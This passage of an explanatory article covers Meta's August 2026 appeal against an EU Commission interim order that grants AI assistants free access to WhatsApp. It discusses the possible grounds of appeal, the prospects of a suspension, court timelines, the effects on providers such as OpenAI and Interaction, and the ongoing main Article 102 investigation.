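Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May confirmed that it filed its appeal in August 2026. A company normally has two months and ten days to challenge a Commission decision, so Meta used most of that time. Ferrari and Hirst described the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures.

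Slaughter and May announced the appeal without setting out Meta's grounds. Before Meta filed it, Steptoe thought the company might argue that the matter was not urgent, or that AI assistants were not near a tipping point and so faced no serious and irreparable harm. Meta could also dispute the Commission's use of *Android Auto*, or argue that free access went further than necessary because a cost-based fee would also have let assistants return.

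Meta's appeal does not suspend the order. To have it suspended until the judgment, Meta would have to apply separately and show that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before then. The court would also weigh Meta's interests against those of the assistants' providers and the public. IMS Health won such a suspension in 2001, but Meta would probably find it harder because EU courts rarely treat a purely financial loss as irreparable, and Meta can easily afford to carry the messages while it waits.

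There is no public sign that Meta asked for a suspension. If it did, the request had apparently not succeeded by mid-October, when Meta's documentation still listed free access in the EEA.

Competition cases in the General Court often take two years or more, although the court can speed up urgent ones. If it rules on this case in late 2028, the order will have less than a year left and, whoever wins, AI assistants will already have had most of the protection the Commission intended.

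An early victory for Meta would be much more disruptive. Meta never removed the ban from its contract, so if the court annulled the order, the exception for the EEA would lose its basis. Meta could then bring back the ban or the fee, though doing so during the main investigation would be risky.

ChatGPT's users could fairly easily continue in OpenAI's own app, especially if they had linked their accounts. Losing access to WhatsApp would hurt Poke more because Interaction designed it to work inside messaging apps. A small company therefore has to decide how much to spend on attracting WhatsApp users it could lose after a single judgment.

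### The main investigation

The main investigation was still open when the Commission published the full text of the order on 20 October. The Commission does not appear to have announced any further steps by early December, a year after it opened the case.

Both Statements of Objections so far concerned interim measures. Before the Commission can rule that Meta broke Article 102, it has to set out its full case, let Meta answer it, and prove the infringement rather than only show that it is probable.

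Meta and the Commission could still settle, as the Commission and Broadcom did, but the order has strengthened the Commission's bargaining position. In May, the fee would have returned unless the two sides agreed on something better, whereas assistants now have free access for up to three years unless Meta wins in court. The Commission therefore has less reason than it had in May to accept a limit on free messages, and Meta has more reason to offer a generous one.
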